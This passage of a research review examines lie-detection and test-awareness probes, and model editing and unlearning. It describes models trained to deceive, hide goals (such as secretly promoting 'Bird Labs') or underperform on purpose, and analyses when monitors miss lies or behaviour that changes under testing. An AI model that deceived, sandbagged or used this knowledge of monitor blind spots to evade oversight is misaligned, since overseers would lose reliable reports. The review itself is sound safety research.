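*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in how the released code set the alarm threshold. The code pooled the scores of individual words and parts of words from all the ordinary answers instead of first averaging them within each answer. With the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2%, so the original threshold must have allowed more than 1% false alarms.

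*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduced the probe, notes that the training set used only true statements. The two halves of each pair therefore contained the same true statement and differed only in the instruction. A probe that detected the instruction would have done perfectly in training without detecting any lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this probe and seven other truth and deception probes from earlier work. They asked three models questions such as whether the Earth is round, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. For Llama 3.3 70B, most probes separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) between 0.86 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. But the false answers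 always followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by reading the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt.

They built three further tests in which truth and a likely correlate always point in opposite directions:

- *Likelihood*: earlier examples reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
- *Character's belief*: the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
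- *Compliance*: the model must put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

| What the probe trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
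| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The team's own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A score near 0 means a probe ranks nearly every answer the wrong way round. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance, and the exception scored 0 on the character's belief. So the probes seem to respond partly to whether the model is doing as it was told.

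The team trained its own probe on simple facts plus cases where the prompt demands a wrong answer. These cases separate truth from compliance and likelihood, so the probe's perfect scores on those two tests are expected. Its score of 0.976 after the characters' prompts is better evidence, because it had not been trained on such characters. There are probably more correlates to find. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

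These scores also depend on what the probe is supposed to detect. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant. Someone checking whether the model contradicts its current character would count the flat-earther's answer as honest, and some of the low scores would then be correct readings.

"Deception" may not name a single property either. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which type of deception to look for and matching the probe to it.

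### Lies and honest mistakes

To validate a lie detector, researchers need examples that they know to be lies. In this field, a lie is usually a statement that the model believes to be false, and a model "believes" something, roughly, if it would say so without any pressure to say otherwise. This creates four possibilities:

| | The model believes what it says | The model disbelieves what it says |
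|---|---|---|
| **The statement is true** | Ordinary honest answer | Lie that happens to be true |
| **The statement is false** | Honest mistake | Ordinary lie |

A lie detector and a falsehood detector agree on ordinary honest answers and ordinary lies. A test that uses only facts the model knows well contains only these cases, so both detectors can score 100%. An honest mistake distinguishes them, because only the falsehood detector should flag it. For example, a model may give an honest but wrong answer about an event after its training ended. A monitor that flags this answer as a lie isn't specifically detecting lies, even if it scored well on familiar facts such as the capitals of countries.

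Researchers can recognise an honest mistake only if they know what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives three reasons why this is hard. The paper is mainly about strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any idea of what they think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may likewise have learned only to give wrong answers when that name appears.

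The model may also be playing a part. In one published test of honesty, the model is given the role of a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by describing its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction, in which case a lie told by the character would not be a lie to the reader.

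A prompt can change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to convince otherwise. They think Gemini may have been sincere when it said "I am Qwen."

Cooney and colleagues add that proving a model disbelieves its own statement is a kind of lie detection, so test sets can include only lies that some method can already catch. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

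They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One had learned that the user is a woman and that it should deny knowing this. It used the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender, though it wrote in its reasoning that it did know.

On these models, the 2025 deception probe did little better than chance. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie. The accuracy of a probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in it.

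Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with larger probes that read several layers and many words at once. They trained these on about 150,000 transcripts whose text shows whether a statement is false, for instance because the statement contradicts a document the model has just read. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues.

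In one comparison, two models each deny having a particular goal, but only one of them has it. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so a reader could not tell the denials apart. The probe still separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%, so it could not have been relying on wording. It may have been detecting falsehood rather than dishonesty, though, because the dishonest denial was also the false one.

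Two of their weaker results come closer to an honest mistake. The probe scored only 63% on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The researchers argue that this model may not know it does this, so its denial may be false but sincere. When they put an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the score rose to 93%. The denial was false both times and only the model's information had changed, so the rise is what one would expect if the example turned an honest mistake into a lie. The example could also have affected the probe in some other way, so it would be valuable to repeat the test on many more models.

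Another model promoted a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only when its prompt identified the user as a business customer. When the model falsely denied having this goal, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. Perhaps the character the model plays for free users doesn't have the goal, so its denials are sincere.

On Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, the same probes had an AUROC of at least 98% for all but the smallest model. But another AI model had labelled these answers "deceptive" if they were false, even though a model that had learned only the official version of an event would be making an honest mistake. The models answered some of these questions truthfully, which is some evidence that they had learned more than the official version, but a probe that detected falsehood rather than deception could have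 had the same score.

### Probes for awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so researchers want to know when this happens. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones and reported that the probes worked on new data sets. But test prompts often have a distinctive format, such as a question with four lettered options.

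In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used four kinds of prompt with Llama 3.1 8B to separate format from purpose. Devbunova trained a standard probe on only benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and another probe on all four kinds.

| Prompts | Purpose | Labelled "test" by the standard probe | Labelled "test" by the probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
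| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines of dialogue from a test | Test | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary requests | Use | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was right about 99% of the time on the kinds of prompt it was trained on. On an equal mix of all four kinds, its accuracy would be 51%. A probe that tracks only format would score 50% on that mix, because format and purpose coincide half the time. Rewriting ordinary requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe seems to follow layout rather than style.

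The better probe may have detected another correlate. Its dialogue came from a single data set, and a language model had rewritten the ordinary requests. Because the test examples came from the same sources as the training examples, the probe could have learned to recognise that data set and that model's wording. A single line of dialogue may contain no sign that it belongs to a test. Devbunova describes some of these data as approximations.

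The model can also be wrong about whether a prompt is a test. A monitor for *awareness* should raise an alarm when the model misclassifies an ordinary multiple-choice question as a test, and should stay silent when the model fails to recognise a real one. The standard probe's apparent errors could therefore be correct readings of a model that has misclassified the prompt. To find out, researchers would need separate evidence of how the model classifies the prompt, such as its written reasoning or a change in its behaviour. Hua and colleagues provided behavioural evidence by training a model to act differently when tested, then finding a direction whose removal suppressed the difference.

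### When reliable prediction is enough

In practice, a monitor may only need to predict bad behaviour, whatever its probe represents. Cooney and colleagues call a version of this the *weak hope*. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general, not lying specifically, can still help auditors decide where to look, alongside other tools. The *strong hope* is that a detector could support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal *G*, with at least 95% probability". They consider the weak hope plausible, but the strong hope out of reach for the methods they tested.

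The reply is right when the monitor is used under the conditions in which it was validated and someone checks its alarms. Suppose one denial in 100 is a lie, and a probe catches 94% of lies with false alarms on 3% of honest denials, as in the comparison of two models with one goal. About 24% of its alarms will be correct. An alarm is therefore poor proof that a particular denial is a lie, but it is a good way to choose which transcripts to read.

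However, training conditions are least likely to match conditions in use where an internal monitor would be most useful. If every lie followed an instruction to lie, a program that read the prompt would do as well as a probe. People want to read internal states in the hope of catching lies that can't be detected from the text, and they have the fewest labelled examples of those lies.

A change of setting also affects what silence means. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model secretly promotes Bird Labs, asks it, and hears a denial. The probe stays silent. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the two catch rates for the Bird Labs model give:

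- asking as a business customer: (0.1 × 0.06) / (0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 0.7%
- asking as a free user: (0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 10%

The absence of an alarm is nearly conclusive in one setting and provides no evidence in the other, though the two differ only in a line about the type of customer. An auditor can investigate a false alarm, but nothing alerts them to a missed lie. A high average score is therefore not enough for a company that cites the absence of alarms as evidence that its model is safe. The company also needs results from cases that separate lying from its correlates, in settings like the one where the monitor raised no alarm.

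## What this means for editing or removing what a model knows

An edit that targets the wrong property changes the model, whereas a monitor that tracks one only gives false readings. Suppose engineers try to change a model's answer about one person, or remove all its knowledge of that person, by altering the weights that seem to store the facts. If those weights respond to the person's name rather than to the person, the edit may also change answers about other people with that name, and may not change answers to questions that describe the person without naming them.

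### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a well-known method for rewriting a single fact, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They began by looking for the place where a model recalls the fact, using a procedure called causal tracing:

1. They give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
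2. They run it again after adding random noise to the numbers that encode "The Space Needle". The model usually loses the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one of the recorded activations. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, the answer depends on something that this activation carries.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Putting back one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Tracing can't distinguish a representation of the building from a representation of its name, because the noise hides both.

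ROME then edits one MLP module in a middle layer. It treats a weight matrix *W* in that module as a lookup table that maps a *key* *k* (the pattern that identifies a subject) to a *value* *Wk* (what the module adds about that subject).

1. The researchers put the subject's name after 50 short random texts and average the activations at the name's last token. This average is the key *k*\*.
2. They search for a value *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", but hardly changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a".
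3. They change *W* so that *k*\* now produces *v*\*, with as little disturbance as possible to other keys.

The formula for the last step also shows who else the edit affects. A subject with a different key *k* receives this share of the change:

(*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

Here *C* describes how keys vary across ordinary text. In a simplified example without *C*, a key has only two entries, one for the name "Curie" and one for being a physicist. If Pierre Curie's key is (0.8, 0.6), an edit to him also applies 80% of the change to a chef called Curie, whose key is (1, 0), and 60% to the physicist Robert Millikan, whose key is (0, 1). The edit spreads to other subjects according to what the key represents, whether or not the engineer knows what that is.

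*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies similar reasoning to ordinary further training. The overlap between the keys of new and old subjects determines which old facts a model loses. When the new subjects were random identifiers, which overlap little with real names, the model's accuracy on old facts fell by at most 4 percentage points, even after training on a million new facts.

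In one test of ROME, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but still placed Millikan in astronomy, as it had (wrongly) before the edit. Over 7,500 edits, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer was still the more likely of the two in 75.4% of prompts, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary training on the new fact reduced that share to 40.4%.

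These scores show that ROME is fairly precise, but not whether it edits what the model represents about Curie or how it responds to the words "Pierre Curie". The rephrased prompts kept the subject's name unchanged, and the researchers chose the similar subjects because they shared the old answer, not the name.

### Where tracing finds a fact and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Edits in the layers that editors usually change worked, even though tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere. In layer 6, the usual choice for the editing method ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close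 to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little for three other editing methods and for other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer to edit explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

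Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights held the original fact, and even weaker evidence that they represented the person the fact was about.

Tracing can correctly identify where information passes through a model even if an engineer can best change that information somewhere else, so the result doesn't show that tracing is wrong. It also doesn't help determine whether an activation represents Pierre Curie or only his name, because either kind of activation could restore the right answer during tracing, and an edit elsewhere could override either.

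### Whether an edit carries over to what follows from it

If an edit changes what a model represents about a person, it should also change the answers that follow from the new fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to test this (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2023). One of its edits gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows ROME's accuracy on GPT-2 XL for five kinds of question, counting only edits that worked and questions the model could answer beforehand.

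| What the question tests | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An alias | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | At least 86.8% |
| A fact about the new sibling | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| A description of Prince | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| A fact that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6% |
| A logical consequence | The sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | 26.5% |

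The high score for aliases suggests that the edit isn't tied to a single string. The low score for descriptions may mean that the edit is still tied to names, or that the model identifies Prince too late for the edit to take effect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) discusses this "hop-too-late" problem, which affects questions that take more than one step. If the model identifies the founder as Prince only after the layer that ROME edited, it never retrieves the new sibling there, so the edit would fail on the description even if the edited weights responded to Prince himself.

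Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights alone and beginning the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average, so the model could draw many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt. But *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that both kinds of edit succeeded on the fact itself and did much worse on questions with several steps.

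Other recent results are similar. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli et al., 2026) found that edited models recall the new fact accurately but often fail to update related knowledge. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that success drops sharply when models answer questions as they would in ordinary use, and when edits are made one after another. But *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that edits a fact together with the facts that depend on it, and this method scored 9.4% higher than the best earlier one on questions with two to four steps.

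In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that many edits only tie a name to an output. In their example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it does the same when the sentence ends in "is not". All nine methods they tested failed in this way on all four data sets. A general weakness with negation could explain part of this, but not why the methods also did much worse when the model only had to judge the new fact true or false.

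### Making a model forget a person

Removing a person from a model is harder to define than changing one fact, because the model must lose many facts but keep closely related ones. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around 200 famous people. Once Stephen King has been removed, a model should no longer answer correctly when asked who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

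The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the targets and 11,379 about related people and things. Some of the questions about the targets use one of nine tactics to recover the facts, such as using an alias, asking in another language, or describing the person and asking who it is. The table shows roughly what percentage of the correct answer Llama 3 8B reproduced, averaged over 100 people whom the researchers removed from the model one at a time. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training, so that the model becomes less likely to produce text about the person. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is a modified version of gradient ascent.

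| Method | Filling in blanks | Plain questions | Questions using the nine tactics | Related people and things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| An instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Training to say "I do not know the answer" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

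Training the model to say it doesn't know works well on plain questions, but the model still answers most fill-in-the-blank questions correctly, so it has kept the facts. Every removal method also damaged knowledge of related people and things. Among the nine tactics for drawing out the removed facts, asking the model to identify the person from a description was one of the most effective.

Two findings suggest that removal may affect names more than facts. Jin and colleagues got better results when they retrained only a few early layers, and suggest that retraining these layers may distort the meaning of keywords connected with the person. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B raised the loss more than twice as much for proper nouns as for common nouns.

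An earlier attempt to remove a fictional world had a similar weakness. After the training in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), a model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and said his two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". But *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model still described him correctly when asked in Russian. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that multi-step questions recovered more facts than direct ones for five removal methods and most of the models tested.

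### What the side effects show about content

The pattern of damage can help to show what a removal acted on. If a model loses facts about namesakes, the removal probably acted on the name. If it loses facts about associates, it probably acted on a context they share. If the facts survive under an alias or a description, it probably acted on one surface form and not on the person. The table applies this to Elon Musk. (It concerns what a model loses, whereas the earlier table for Obama concerned when a unit fires.)

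| What the removal acted on | Namesake: "Where is Elon University?" | Associate: "What is Gwynne Shotwell's job at SpaceX?" | Description: "Which brain-implant company did the person who proposed the Hyperloop help to found?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Musk himself | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| A shared context, such as his companies | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| The model in general | Lost | Lost | Lost |

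In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) ran two of these three tests on Musk. They used 300 questions and answers to train models to forget him, then gave the models multiple-choice questions that described him by one fact and asked for another. They used only questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying Musk.

Unlearning with NPO did not eliminate Qwen3-8B's knowledge of Musk. Its score for direct answers about him fell from 0.311 to 0.112, but it still correctly answered 64.9% of the questions that didn't name him, and it wrote his name in its reasoning on 92.2% of those questions. In one example, an "unlearned" Qwen model got from the Hyperloop to Neuralink by working out that both were connected with Musk.

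Accuracy on questions about people associated with Musk fell from 100% to 75.8%. The drop might reflect context they share with him, but it might also reflect general damage to the model, which had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask equally difficult questions about people unconnected to Musk.

The scores for Musk don't cover namesakes, but *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested for them with the Challenger space shuttle disaster. It trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget the disaster, then asked ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". With one method, the model went wrong only when the word was capitalized, which suggests a filter for a token. With NPO, the model brought up the disaster in two answers, although the questions weren't about it.

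After the removal, Musk's name still led the model to facts about him in some contexts. The model often used his name in its own reasoning to reach the right answer. When Maharjan and Liu told it not to mention the name, its accuracy on 50 questions it had previously got right fell to 63%. The results for Musk therefore do not show that the removal acted only on his name.

The removal may instead have mostly damaged the model's ability to answer one type of question. The direct questions required a written answer, while the others were multiple choice, a format that Jin and colleagues found good at recovering forgotten facts. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which removal did the most damage to answers to questions worded like those used in the removal. Researchers could check by putting Musk's name back into the same multiple-choice questions. If accuracy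 then fell, the name would be the likely cause.

When facts about a person survive an edit and the model can still recall them from a description, it doesn't necessarily represent the person. For less famous people, the models in *ShadowBench* never wrote the name in their reasoning but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions correctly. The models may have linked one fact directly to another, with no unit for the person in between.

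Damage to related entities can be just as ambiguous. In *Selective Amnesia* (2023), researchers made an image generator forget Angelina Jolie. Its pictures of Jennifer Aniston changed slightly, and those of Oprah Winfrey hardly changed. Jolie and Aniston are both actresses of about the same age, and the press has often written about them together. The model could have connected them by appearance, profession or context, and a single comparison can't show which.

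### Editing without a theory of content

An edit can succeed whether the edited weights represent a particular entity or only its correlates. If a model must stop giving out someone's address, it doesn't matter whether those weights represented the person, the name or the street, provided the address no longer comes out. The finding that ROME works in layers where tracing doesn't find the fact supports this.

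But success on direct questions is then little evidence about other cases, so the engineer has to test these separately:

- the same facts under aliases, descriptions, other languages and other question formats;
- namesakes, associates, and unrelated people in similarly worded questions;
- facts that follow from the edit, and facts that should stay the same.

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) includes an audit of this kind, with prompts that identify a person only by aliases or clues. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) adds that a model should give sensible replies about the person it has forgotten and should not invent facts. The choice of neighbours matters too. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the items closest to the forgotten ones in the model's representation space suffered most, so an average over all other knowledge can hide serious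 damage to a few people. (With a sparse autoencoder feature, absorption is a further reason to test widely, since other features may carry part of the concept.)

The number of questions limits how low a recovery rate a test can establish. If the true recovery rate were 1%, the chance of recovering nothing in 300 independent questions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 failures in a row are good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but only for questions of the same kind. If all 300 were in English, they would provide almost no evidence about the rate in Russian.

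### Claiming that a person's data are gone

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and Article 4(1) defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, conclude that a test of removal should check whether anyone could still identify or reconstruct the person from what the model retains. A model that no longer responds to a person's name could easily fail such a test.

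Researchers taught facts about 60 invented people to models that process images and text, then tried to remove what the models knew about five of them. In one model, a method reduced correct answers about the five people's attributes from 98.6% to 44.8%, while accuracy for everyone else stayed at 93.7%. But on questions that required combining clues about a person and their relationships, the model's score rose slightly, from 71.1% to 75.6%. Guessing can't explain most of that score, because the model had scored only 24.4% before it learned about these people. Another method brought the score back to 24.4%, but it also reduced correct answers about the people it was supposed to keep from 100% to 9.1%.

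Later edits may also partly undo a removal. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) removed knowledge of the Eiffel Tower from a model and then removed two unrelated concepts. After the later removals, the loss on the Eiffel Tower facts fell from 8.91 to 4.85, equivalent to a typical probability rising from about 0.01% to 0.8%. That is still far below the original 95%, but an audit done before the later edits would no longer be accurate.

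A company that says it has removed someone's data should therefore specify the version of the model, the kinds of questions it asked, how many of them still recovered some of the data, and how the removal affected what the model knows about the person's namesakes and associates. If the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan asked for his data to be erased, an edit that targeted his name might damage what the model knows about the basketball player and still leave the researcher identifiable from his papers. Switching off an entity cell while the model runs, as Yona and colleagues did, would not support a claim of erasure, because the weights remain the same.

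Keeping facts outside the weights makes deletion easier to check. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) studied models that look facts up in an external database. After deletion, the weights alone supplied the deleted fact in about 0.11% of cases. But in one test, the researchers deleted a fact under every listed name for its subject, and the model still found the answer in an entry that referred to the subject in different words.
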